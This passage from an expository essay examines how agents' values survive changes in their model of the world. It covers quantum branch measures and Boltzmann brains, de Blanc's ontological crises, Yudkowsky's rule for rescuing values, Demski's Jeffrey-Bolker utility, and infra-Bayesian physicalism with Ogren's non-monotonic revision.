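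Kent's objection seems serious. The argument from the two displays supports the Born rule if Alice has probabilities to assign, but it does not show that she has any.

### Copies and Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms from random fluctuations and lasts only a moment. In a universe that lasts long enough, some of these brains should match yours exactly, including your apparent memories. Suppose there is one ordinary copy of you, living on a planet, and a million Boltzmann copies. If you give every copy the same probability of being you, as Elga recommends for Dr. Evil, you have only about a one in a million chance of being the ordinary one. You should then expect your experiences to become chaotic almost at once.

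Sebens and Carroll's theory does not solve this problem. A stronger version of their premise, on which the time and place of a copy are also irrelevant, implies that identical copies within a branch are equally probable. Boltzmann copies would then count as much as ordinary ones. Copies in different branches count according to the branches' weights, which can help only if the weights shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. For example, suppose the number of observers in a branch doubles every billion years. If the branch's weight falls to a third in that time, each period contributes two thirds as much as the one before, and the total is finite. If the weight only halves, every period contributes the same amount, and the total is infinite.

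Counting gives no answer at all if there are infinitely many copies of each kind. We could list them as ordinary, Boltzmann, ordinary, Boltzmann, and so on, which suggests that half are ordinary. We could also list the same copies with two Boltzmann brains after each ordinary one, which suggests a third. To get a definite answer, we need a measure, a rule for how much each copy or group of copies counts. (The difficulty is worse if every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark proposes.)

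This is why Yudkowsky required a successful reduction to use only physics and logic and not to imply that he should expect Boltzmann-brain chaos. He had seen no account that met both conditions. If the measure is a basic fact about how real each copy is, it is a third ingredient beyond physics and logic. But if talk of degrees of reality is nonsense, he saw no way to say that orderly copies of him are more common than Boltzmann copies. He admitted in the comments that his own picture of the world still contained reality fluid and that reality fluid might never be reduced, though he bet heavily on reduction in this case.

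The belief that you are a Boltzmann brain undermines itself, because if you were one, your evidence for the physics that predicts Boltzmann brains would consist of memories that formed by chance. That is a good reason not to accept the belief, but it doesn't supply a measure on which the belief is improbable.

A measure is a mathematical function, so logic can describe it, and physics supplies the amplitudes and the copies. It is harder to explain what makes one measure correct, much as it was hard to explain which function the word "fair" refers to.

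### Can the measure be a preference?

Perhaps no fact makes a measure over branches or copies correct, and the measure only represents how much an agent cares about each one. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* defends a view of this kind for quantum branches. On this view, an agent about to make a measurement is not uncertain about what will happen. She cares about each of her futures the way someone with only one future would care about it, and the Born rule is a principle of rationality for weighing those futures against each other.

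The arithmetic is the same as for probabilities. Suppose a bet costs $20 and pays $50 if Alice's particle is "down". She gains $30 in the "down" branch and loses $20 in the "up" branch:

0.1 × $30 − 0.9 × $20 = −$15

She should refuse. If she cared about the two branches equally, the result would be +$5 and she should accept.

This satisfies Yudkowsky's first condition, because the weights belong to the agent's utility function and not to the universe. It also implies that an agent that might be a Boltzmann brain loses nothing by planning as though it were one of the ordinary copies, since a brain that lasts a fraction of a second can't carry out any plans.

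The first problem is that the weights may be arbitrary. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and cares only about the branches where it wins is not wrong about any fact. Wallace's principles would rule out this preference as irrational, but his proof does not cover copies and Boltzmann brains, so the principles would have to be extended to them.

Treating the measure as a preference also makes it harder to learn from experiments. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that her particle has weights of 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", or the reverse. If the weights are probabilities, seeing "up" should raise her confidence in the first hypothesis from 50 to 90 percent. But if they only represent how much she cares about each branch, it is unclear why the result should change her mind, since some copy of her sees "up" on either hypothesis. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic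 multiverse* conjectures a link between rational action and the testing of theories that would solve this problem. Without such a link, physicists would lose their evidence for quantum mechanics, including their evidence that the branches exist.

Yudkowsky's second condition has a similar problem. An agent that cares only about its orderly copies will act as though the next moment will be orderly, but its preferences give it no reason to believe it will be. Most people think they have good reason to expect the floor to stay where it is, whatever they care about.

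The view that a branch's weight measures only an agent's concern also raises a moral problem. The philosopher Huw Price argues that an agent might refuse to let one of its successors suffer for the benefit of the others. Wallace replies that an agent can give suffering a very low utility and still follow the Born rule, unless it refuses to accept suffering in any branch, however small the weight. He rules out that refusal because no physical agent can make infinitely fine distinctions between actions. But suppose somebody is in agony in a branch with a weight of one in a billion. That branch contains hardly any agony if weight measures reality, but if weight measures only concern, the agony is as real as any other and the agent has decided to count it for a billionth as much.

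## What happens to values when physics redescribes what they are about?

Someone who comes to believe the many-worlds theory has to decide how much to care about each of many futures, having always assumed there would be only one. De Blanc calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. The crisis occurs when an agent's utility function refers to things that its improved model of the world no longer contains.

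Wei Dai gives a simple example in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). A robot collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins and furniture, and its utility function is defined over those objects. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colors as input, so it crashes when it receives particles, even though the coins are still on the floor.

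A reader pointed out that if the thesis is true and everything in the robot's old model was real, then some version of its utility function can be written in terms of particles. The robot would still have to find that version and decide what to do about anything in the old model that wasn't real.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc's method translates an agent's utility function from its old model, O₀, to its new one, O₁. The agent has a utility function U for states of O₀, so it needs a map, φ, from each state of O₁ to the matching state of O₀. The utility of a new state s is then U(φ(s)). A new state may not match any single old one, so φ gives each old state a probability, and the agent averages the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

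De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent observes something. A table of probabilities, T₀ˣ, describes how action x changes the state in the old model, and T₁ˣ does the same for the new one. He also introduces a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which doesn't have to be an exact inverse. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other:

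T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ  
T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹

In the first line, read from right to left, the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, works out what action x would do there, and translates the result back. This result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also agree after translation.

De Blanc measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes using approximate probabilities instead of the true ones. If the true chances are 50–50 and the approximation gives 90–10, the divergence is 0.74 bits. He chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

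### Four positions turn out to be five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result from ten runs was:

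| New position | Matching old position | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The goal survives because each model has exactly one position where the agent sees the right end, and the map pairs these two positions. The new middle position has no single counterpart, but this doesn't matter because both candidates had a utility of zero.

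Other goals would change more. Suppose the agent had wanted to be as far right as possible, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the old positions. The translated utilities are about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The order is the same, but the two middle steps are now worth half as much as the outer ones, although every step was worth the same in the original goal. An agent that has to weigh risks could make different choices.

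De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open how to handle new sensors, time steps of different lengths and continuous models. In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought the search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology raises many philosophical problems. Another asked why he chose Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap the true and approximate probabilities (from 0.74 bits to 0.53 in the example above). His total treats the two models alike, which helps, but he doesn't argue for this measure over others.

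The method also cannot identify an old category as a mistake. Suppose that in the old model, walking down the corridor sometimes led to a haunted position. The new model could simulate this only if the map classified some new positions as at least partly haunted.

### Valuing warmth

In *Rescuing the utility function* on Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes a rule for humans in this situation. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves, in the same way that they want their friends to be happy, not just to seem happy. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing fast particles gives nobody a warm feeling, so some people despair and conclude that warmth was always an illusion.

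Yudkowsky answers that the warm water still contains heat, and that heat turned out to have parts. His rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, you should by default feel about Y the way you felt about X. Someone who follows this rule and preferred warm summers to cold winters will still prefer them.

He argues that scientists discovered heat is not fundamental, not that it does not exist. The further claim that only fundamental heat could be worth wanting is a value judgment, which people are free to reject. Our emotions respond automatically to the brain's built-in picture of the world, so a description of particles does not stir them.

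People therefore don't have to despair, but the rule doesn't always determine which Y they should value. A bath at 40°C contains far more heat than a cup of tea at 90°C. People who valued "warmth" would have to decide whether they wanted high temperatures or large amounts of heat, and they may never have thought about the difference. If they chose to value moving molecules, they would have to count an airless oven full of radiation as cold.

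Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which people had valued both the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace. They might decide that they value two different physical things, or they might feel differently about one of them once they knew how little the two have in common.

### Values built on mistakes

Some values come with a false theory attached. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learned that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the most similar thing that does, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it makes more sense to go back to the feelings they had about warmth before they adopted the theory, and connect those to the motion of particles.

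Yudkowsky treats divine command theory, the view that goodness is whatever God wants, in the same way. A believer who loses faith could mourn the loss forever, find the nearest thing to God and obey that, or return to the moral feelings that the theory was meant to explain. He expects most people to find the last option most appealing.

However, the belief that everyone has rights owes something historically to the belief that God created all souls equal, so anyone who went back and discarded every conclusion with a factual error in its history might lose the belief in rights too. Yudkowsky leaves open whether to preserve people's moral theories. He gives this risk as a reason to do so, and the incoherence and cruelty of many such theories as a reason not to.

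LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai doubts that it is a severe one, because a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from the same world without the gods. A reader objected that someone who had put God's wishes ahead of everything else would suddenly be left with only considerations that had never affected their decisions.

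### Why not stop caring?

Yudkowsky admits that an agent can also resolve the crisis by dropping the value. Someone who no longer cares about warmth doesn't want to start again, just as someone who values the motion of particles doesn't want to stop. Both positions are consistent, so consistency alone gives a confused person no reason to prefer either. Yudkowsky appeals instead to that person's intuitions, because he thinks few people would find it sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

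He also notices that "we should rescue our values" contains the word "should", which itself needs rescuing. He says this is self-consistent rather than circular. But giving up on "should" is self-consistent too, so the argument depends on the appeal to intuition.

Dai took nihilism more seriously. In people's everyday picture of the world, the self, other people and inanimate matter are basic, and pain is like a label attached to a person. Evolution built this picture piecemeal. Many people dislike arbitrary moral rules, so they would accept only a principled translation into physics, and there may not be one. A reader thought the real problem was that there are too many translations. If we only require the robot to keep collecting change in ordinary houses, countless utility functions over particles would work. But this supports Dai's worry, because having to pick one from so many would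 make the choice arbitrary.

People avoid the problem for now by keeping their old picture of the world and using physics only where it helps. A doctor can use chemistry to choose a painkiller without deciding which patterns of particles are pain. Dai doubts this will work in a future where people have many copies or merge into group minds.

### Which values should people keep?

Two days later Dai raised a related problem about personal identity. In quantum mechanics, swapping two electrons changes nothing, so there is no fact about which electron is which. Yudkowsky had argued from this in *Timeless Identity* that people have no reason to care whether their future bodies contain the same particles. In *Beware Selective Nihilism*, Dai (2012) took him to be discarding the value of physical continuity because it doesn't exist in fundamental physics. Pain and happiness don't appear there either,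 so the same reasoning would discard them too.

Tyrrell McAllister, another commenter, replied that what matters is whether something reduces to physics, not whether it is fundamental. Pain might reduce to physics, while "the same electron" refers to nothing. This distinction is sound, and the thesis also relies on it. But Dai answered that Yudkowsky had ruled out only one meaning of "physical continuity". People nearly always agree about which of tomorrow's objects is a continuation of which of today's, so they are probably tracking something real, even if it has no simple definition in physics.

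Yudkowsky said he still cared about continuity, but now thought it consisted of a chain of causes or a lasting pattern instead of persisting particles. Dai suspected that people value several kinds of continuity, and advised them to keep all their apparent values until somebody understands ontological crises better. A person who wrongly discards a value and lives without it for long enough may never get it back. Dai's advice is sensible as long as the values don't conflict.

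### Stepping into a teleporter

A teleporter makes two of these values conflict. It scans your body, destroys it, and builds an exact copy somewhere else.

| Case | Does the body continue? | Does the mind continue? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | Yes | Yes |
| Teleporter | No | Yes |
| Slow changes that turn you into someone with a very different mind | Yes | No |

Dai observes that people are typically reluctant to use the teleporter or to undergo the slow changes, which suggests that they value both kinds of continuity. Yudkowsky's rule is to value whatever survival turned out to consist of. In ordinary life survival consists of both, and the rule doesn't determine how much each is worth without the other.

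Parfit thought the mind was nearly all that matters. In one of his cases, a man is scanned and replicated. He survives the scan but will soon die of a heart attack, while his Replica will live for another forty years. The two can talk to each other, so they seem to be different people. Parfit nevertheless argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

Holden Karnofsky goes further in Cold Takes' *What counts as death*. It seems to him that he stops existing every moment and a new person replaces him, and that memory creates the illusion of a single continuing self. If so, a teleporter only does what already happens in any ordinary minute. Under Yudkowsky's rule, if the survival you valued was a series of replacements all along, you should value the replacements rather than conclude that ordinary life is as bad as death.

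Yudkowsky also saw a factual question here, because he wanted to know whether to expect to see the destination or nothing. Dai thought there might be no single right answer, and that people expect one because persons are basic in their everyday model. On that view, the answer depends on how we define "person", just as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is near depends on how we define "sound".

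Yudkowsky suggests asking what you would value if you had always known the facts. The comments on Dai's essay show how hard that is to answer. One reader credited *Star Trek* with removing any distaste for teleporters, but another had watched it and still dreaded them. Carl Shulman suspected that viewers see teleporters as a way to travel instantly, and would react differently if the machine slowly burned the original to ashes and grew the copy in a vat. So people who know the same facts may value different things, depending on how they learned those facts.

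The rule also applies only to values that someone already has. In *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, Kulveit (2025) warns that people are shaping AI systems in their own image and may give them a narrow, human sense of self that the systems don't need. Yudkowsky's argument is no reason to give that sense of self to a mind that never had it.

### Concepts that are guaranteed to translate

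Writers on this subject usually choose examples where what humans would want is fairly obvious, as Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that helps explain why heat is one of the easy cases.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, such as two well-separated portions of a gas. Each explains what the portions have in common by a hidden variable, but the two variables may be quite different. Alice can be sure of calculating hers from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers meets two conditions:

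- Mediation: once you know the variable, neither portion tells you anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the variable from either portion alone.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Bob's variable also has to satisfy mediation, so it must contain all the information that the portions share. That includes the temperature, because each portion reveals it, so anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out the temperature. The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob might use the complete state of one portion as his variable, and Alice could calculate hers from that only if a single portion revealed it.

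The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two results nearly always match. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, on average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a single fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

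If people valued warmth, they could translate this value into any future theory that made the same predictions about gases and fully explained what the portions have in common. But this translation requires Alice and Bob to agree already about what they will observe, and the two corridor models predict different numbers of steps from one end to the other. Wentworth and Lorell answer that a concept can carry over from the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly.

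Many valuable things also fail the redundancy condition. For example, the number of coins in a house cannot be determined from any single room. Dai's robot could still find this number by translating the concept of a coin and then counting. No one knows whether happiness or fairness could be built up from such concepts in the same way.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. *Elementary Condensation* summarizes it as the claim that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, both theories start from agreement about a few observable things, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

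### Finding the concept in a new model

Even when a translation must exist, someone still has to find it. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves across the grid. In the example, scientists know only that two sensors, A and B, respond in sequence surprisingly often, and they suppose that something they call a "glider" is responsible. They train a model that predicts the sensor readings well. Something in the model presumably corresponds to gliders, but the scientists don't know what to look for because they don't know what a glider is made of. People who care about happiness would have much the same problem with a perfect model of the brain.

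Engineers have begun to train translations between AI systems. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a language model that sends another its internal states instead of words, using a small trained network to rescale and interpret them. *The Latent Space* (2026) surveys work that extends this to models from different families. These networks serve a purpose similar to de Blanc's φ. But a translation that works on familiar tasks may fail on unfamiliar ones, just as "same body" and "same mind" pick out the same person in ordinary life but would not after teleportation.

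*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The agent keeps several candidate goals and an uncertain list of the objects in the game, and can revise both as it plays instead of translating a fixed goal. This works for games because the agent eventually finds out whether it has won, but someone translating happiness into physics gets no comparable signal.

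## Must a utility function be defined on physical states?

A programmer has to define happiness in terms of particles only if the agent's utility function takes physical states as its input. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski accepts the standard idea that a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, but he rejects a common view that utility must be defined on physical states.

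### Reductive utility

Demski calls this view reductive utility. It consists of three assumptions:

- A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe. Statements about some basic stuff, such as the positions of particles, describe it fully, and none of these statements follows from the others.
- An agent's preferences form a function from worlds to numbers.
- A computer could calculate that function as accurately as anyone likes.

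The two-stage function U(s) = V(h(s)) fits this pattern if V and h are both computable. An agent with such a function can care about things it never observes, whereas a standard reinforcement learner cares only about the rewards it receives. But once the agent knows where all the particles are, it has no uncertainty left.

The usual reason for the third assumption is that an agent has to use its utility function and can't use one it can't calculate. Demski admitted in the comments that he had made the view more extreme than necessary, since someone could accept the first two assumptions without the third.

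### The button

Requiring utility to be computable excludes some simple preferences. In Demski's example, an agent can press a button on any day it likes, and the days never run out. It gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. Suppose a program could calculate the utility of any such string to within one unit:

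1. Give it the string that is all zeros. It has to print a number between −11 and −9 and stop.
2. Since it stops, it has read only finitely many digits, say the first 1,000.
3. Now give it the history in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001. The first 1,000 digits are the same, so it prints the same number.
4. The correct answer is 10, so the program is wrong by at least 19 units.

The same thing happens wherever the program stops, so no program can compute this utility function. A computable utility function has to be continuous, meaning two worlds that match in enough digits must have nearly the same utility. For example, an agent could value a press on day n at 10/2ⁿ and never pressing at 0. If a program read the first ten digits and found no press, it could safely print 0, because a later press would be worth less than 0.005.

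A defender of reductive utility might be glad to exclude the button because it leads to the procrastination paradox, in which the agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, so it may wait every day and end up with −10. But "nobody is ever tortured again" is also a claim about an endless future, and it seems a sensible thing to want.

The example does not contradict the thesis, because Yudkowsky asked for descriptions in computable or logical form, and "There is a day on which the agent presses the button" describes physical events in ordinary logic. The difficulty also disappears if there are only finitely many possible histories, because a program could then list the utility of each one.

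### Preferences without worlds

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, probabilities and utilities both belong to events, which are things an agent can consider true or false. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, recommended the framework to economists and used the example of going for a swim with friends.

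The swimmer may or may not get a cramp, so the event "I swim" divides into two more specific events, A₁ (I swim and get a cramp) and A₂ (I swim and don't). The averaging rule gives the utility of the whole:

U(A₁ or A₂) = [P(A₁) × U(A₁) + P(A₂) × U(A₂)] / [P(A₁) + P(A₂)]

Suppose A₁ has a probability of 0.02 and a utility of −30, while A₂ has a probability of 0.18 and a utility of 10. The utility of swimming is then

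(0.02 × −30 + 0.18 × 10) / 0.20 = 6

The −30 is an average. Someone who gets a cramp might drown, with a utility of −600, or might not, with a utility of 0. If 5 percent of cramps lead to drowning, the average is −30. If the swimmer then learns that there is a lifeguard, and the 5 percent falls to 1 percent, the utility of a cramp rises to −6 and that of swimming to 8.4. These utilities change even though what the swimmer ultimately wants does not, because in this framework the utility of an event depends on beliefs as well as desires.

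Bolker's version assumes that this dividing can go on forever. Any event, however detailed, splits into more specific ones, so there are no complete worlds and nothing has a utility that is independent of probabilities. Leonard Savage's better-known theory starts from outcomes that have a value of their own, such as his example of a refreshing swim. Broome thinks it is hard to justify in principle treating anything as having a value of its own, because its value always depends on what might follow. He grants that complete possible worlds might be an exception.

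The Jeffrey-Bolker framework also avoids the artificial gambles that people must rank in other theories, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails, although no coin controls the weather. It uses the probabilities that the agent actually assigns to events. We can also infer from an agent's preferences which events it considers equally probable. Suppose A and B each have a utility of 10, C has a utility of 0, and no two of them can happen together. If A and C are equally probable, "A or C" has a utility of 5. "B or C" also has a utility of 5 if B is as probable as A, but 7.5 if B is three times as probable.

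Causal decision theorists object that the framework gives the wrong advice in cases like Newcomb's problem, because it makes an action's value depend partly on what the action is evidence for, and not only on its effects. Broome replies that this objection may be sound against a theory of how to decide, but not against a theory of how good things are. His reply is enough here, because the question is how an agent can value something without reducing it.

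### Tables and quarks

On the reductive view, an agent starts with quarks and has to derive tables from them. Demski starts with the agent, which infers both tables and quarks from its experience. "There is a table in the room" and "there is a quark at this point" are both events, so each can have its own probability and utility, as long as the averaging rule holds. Ben Pace, reviewing *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, wrote that he had held the reductive view until he read it. He thought he could still make decisions if he woke up in Harry Potter's world, so he must be starting from something other than physics.

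This makes an ontological crisis less severe. If Dai's change-collecting robot had worked this way, learning particle physics would have given it new events to consider without deleting the event "the coin is in the jar".

The robot would still have to connect the two vocabularies. Suppose it values happiness at 10 and its absence at 0, and has to choose between two arrangements of particles. If it thinks the first is 70 percent likely to contain happiness and the second 40 percent, their expected utilities are 7 and 4. These probabilities take the place of h, the function that picks out happiness in a physical state. The advantage is that the robot can begin with rough guesses and improve them, whereas a utility function over particles has to include h from the start.

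The averaging rule does not require those guesses ever to become certain. An agent could know every physical and logical fact and still be only 70 percent sure that an arrangement contained happiness. An agent can therefore use the Jeffrey-Bolker framework in the same way whether happiness reduces to physics and logic or is a third kind of fact.

It also handles the button, at least in simple cases. Suppose the agent starts with a 50 percent chance of never pressing, a 25 percent chance of pressing on day 1, 12.5 percent on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the chance that it will ever press falls to one third, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After three days the figures are one ninth and −7.8. Each update is easy to calculate, although no program can calculate the utility of every complete history. (An agent that did these sums would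 press the button at once and get 10.)

Demski would prefer to base the framework on logical induction, which uses something like a market to assign probabilities to unproved sentences. He concedes that if waiting brought some benefit, an agent built this way might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. Its beliefs would be consistent, just as a belief in nonstandard numbers is, but its designers would probably be unhappy with it.

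### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed in a review of Demski's essay that defining utility on physical states is a real problem, but thought he had only hinted at a solution. He doesn't specify the language in which the agent describes events, or how its observations change the utilities it assigns to those events. A complete theory would include both, along with a proof that agents who follow it do well. Demski expects logical induction to fill these gaps, but Kosoy thinks he has yet to show that it can.

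She also doubted that events make preferences like the one about the button much easier to handle. In her counterexample, someone chooses a computer program at random by flipping coins, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. This is easy to simulate for as many days as anyone likes. If p is the chance that a randomly chosen program ever stops, the expected utility is

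10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

But p is a number called Chaitin's constant, and no program can calculate it to arbitrary accuracy. Demski could answer that an agent needs only a reasonable estimate of p. That seems right as practical advice, but then the theory has to explain what makes an estimate reasonable, which is part of what Kosoy found missing.

### Physics and programs together

Kosoy and Alexander Appel published their own solution, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021. It keeps utility functions but defines them on computations instead of physical states. Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy about it in *14*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

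She told him that much of AI theory describes the world from the agent's point of view, as a series of observations. Physicists describe particles or fields, so an agent that wants to use their theories also needs a complicated rule that connects particles to the pixels of its camera. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, the agent may take seriously the idea that the constants of physics change whenever all the pixels are black, because that idea is simple to state in terms of pixels, though extremely complicated in terms of particles. Kosoy expects similar trouble if utility depends directly on physical states, because the agent would need another such rule to connect particles to paperclips or people.

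Her agents avoid these rules by reasoning about physics and programs together:

1. The agent considers hypotheses about the history of the physical universe and the output of every program. One hypothesis might link the number on a calculator's screen to the value of 7 × 9. Each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms, such as particles, fields or strings.
2. The agent uses an operation called the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different.
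3. The agent looks for its own source code among the running programs. If the universe runs that code with the sight of a red room as its input, the agent should expect to see a red room.
4. The agent assigns a utility to each combination of running programs and outputs, and chooses the policy with the best expected utility in the worst case.

To see how the second step works, suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp may depend on the result. If the lamp would certainly be off for 0 and on for 1, the universe runs the program. If the lamp has the same chance of being on either way, it gives no reason to think so. In between, suppose the lamp has a 30 percent chance of being on if the output is 0 and an 80 percent chance if it is 1. The difference is 50 percentage points, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.5. (A rock would normally look the same whatever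 a program's output was, so this test does not imply that it runs every program.)

### Why ordinary probability is not enough

An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns each event a single probability, while an infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of probability distributions and judges each action by the one that gives the worst result. For example, if it thinks a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, it will refuse to pay $4 for a bet that pays $10 on heads, because in the worst case the bet returns only $3 on average. Kosoy and Appel need such sets partly because an agent is smaller than the universe it lives in and so cannot store a complete model of it.

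The bridge transform needs them too. Suppose nothing physical depends on whether a program outputs 0 or 1. The program counts as not running only if the agent's beliefs allow the output to be certainly 0 and also allow it to be certainly 1, with the same physical world in both cases. An agent that allows every probability from 0 to 1 meets this condition. A Bayesian with a single 50–50 belief allows neither certainty, so the program counts as running, as does more or less every other program.

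### Valuing what runs

Kosoy's agents can value many things. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its own source code with the experience of a nice bath and tasty food as input. A kinder one might want the universe to run programs that correspond to other people enjoying themselves, or to a good society. An agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition, and it will try to get the universe to run versions of that model with a lot of paperclips.

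The list of programs is the same whether physicists believe in particles or strings. An agent can therefore adopt a new theory of physics without revising its values, which avoids the kind of ontological crisis that stopped Dai's robot.

A drawback of this approach is that a simulation of a thing is worth as much as the thing itself. Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that her agents could hardly tell them apart.

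The number of copies doesn't matter either. An agent with 80 identical copies is in the same position as an agent with one, because all that counts is whether the universe runs the program with a given input. Kosoy defends this by arguing that it is unclear when two computers become one. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies of an AI, but it is harder to say how many copies there are in a single machine that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. This is a good reason to doubt that copies are always countable, but it is less persuasive when the copies are two people on different planets, both in pain.

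### A utility function that cannot object to torture

A stranger consequence of the original framework, called the monotonicity principle, is that an agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but can never rule one out, because a more detailed description of physics might always reveal more programs. For example, the agent can't be sure that nothing smaller than quantum fields encodes huge numbers of suffering people.

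Since the agent plans for the worst case, this uncertainty changes its preferences. Suppose it cares about only two programs, a happy life worth 10 and a life of torture worth −100. To find the worst case, it has to consider every program that might also be running.

| Programs known to run | Intended utility | Utility in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −100 (torture also runs) |
| Happy life | 10 | −90 (torture also runs) |
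| Torture | −100 | −100 (nothing else runs) |
| Both | −90 | −90 |

In the right-hand column, a universe known to contain torture is no worse than one that may be empty, so the agent has no reason to prevent the torture. More generally, destroying everything is always the worst possible outcome or tied for worst, and creating an extra world can never make things worse. Most people can imagine worlds that would be worse than no world at all. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework, and that she did not understand it well.

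### Ogren's revision

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction, using mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. The original bridge transform, which the paper calls "liberal", includes the possibility that the universe runs every program. The paper introduces a "conservative" version that starts from the possibilities in which no more programs run than the agent's beliefs require. With this version, an agent can be confident that the universe is not running a particular program, so it can object to torture and act to prevent it. In the example, the utilities return to those in the middle column.

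The revision still links knowing a result to running the calculation. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a hypothesis cannot imply that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe computes it. Someone might use a calculator, work it out mentally, or arrange 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. Partial knowledge does not require the full calculation. A man who dislikes both rain and kissing men can conclude that he would not enjoy a man's kiss in a thunderstorm, without anyone simulating his brain in detail. An agent that wants to prevent suffering would have to rely on this kind of general reasoning, because a detailed simulation of suffering in its own memory would count as real suffering.

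Narrowing down your beliefs never adds new possibilities to the result of the liberal transform, but the conservative transform lacks this attractive property. Suppose a program outputs 1 or 2 and you don't know which. The conservative transform treats the program as not running. If you then narrow your belief to "the output is 1", it treats the program as running, a possibility the earlier result excluded. This looks odd, since learning some mathematics should not change which programs the universe runs. But an agent that knows the answer is part of the universe, and it or something else has presumably done the calculation.

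The choice between the two transforms still seems somewhat arbitrary. Ogren suggests looking for a list of desirable properties that only one bridge transform could have. The main evidence for the new definition so far is that it behaves well mathematically. For example, a mixture of two valid hypotheses is also valid. Ogren considers this evidence weak.

The largest piece still missing is a theory of learning. Nobody has proved that these agents would learn enough about their universe to do nearly as well as agents that understood it from the start. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle may still matter here, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't learn with confidence that it is not.

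Researchers have also tried applying the framework to quantum mechanics. Kosoy described to Filan a version in which the universe measures every quantity at once. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each quantity separately, and the agent has no fixed beliefs about how the results are correlated. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops this idea in a simple model, but calls the framework still somewhat tentative. If the idea succeeds, it will give another explanation of why one branch seems more real than another, without adding a degree of reality to physics.

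### Are running programs a mixture of physics and logic?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism supports the thesis more than the other approaches in this section do. A claim about which programs the universe runs is a case of mixed reference, so a utility function over such facts could be stated entirely in terms of physics and logic. The framework comes closer than anything in *Mixed Reference* to a formal account of how an agent could have values of this kind.

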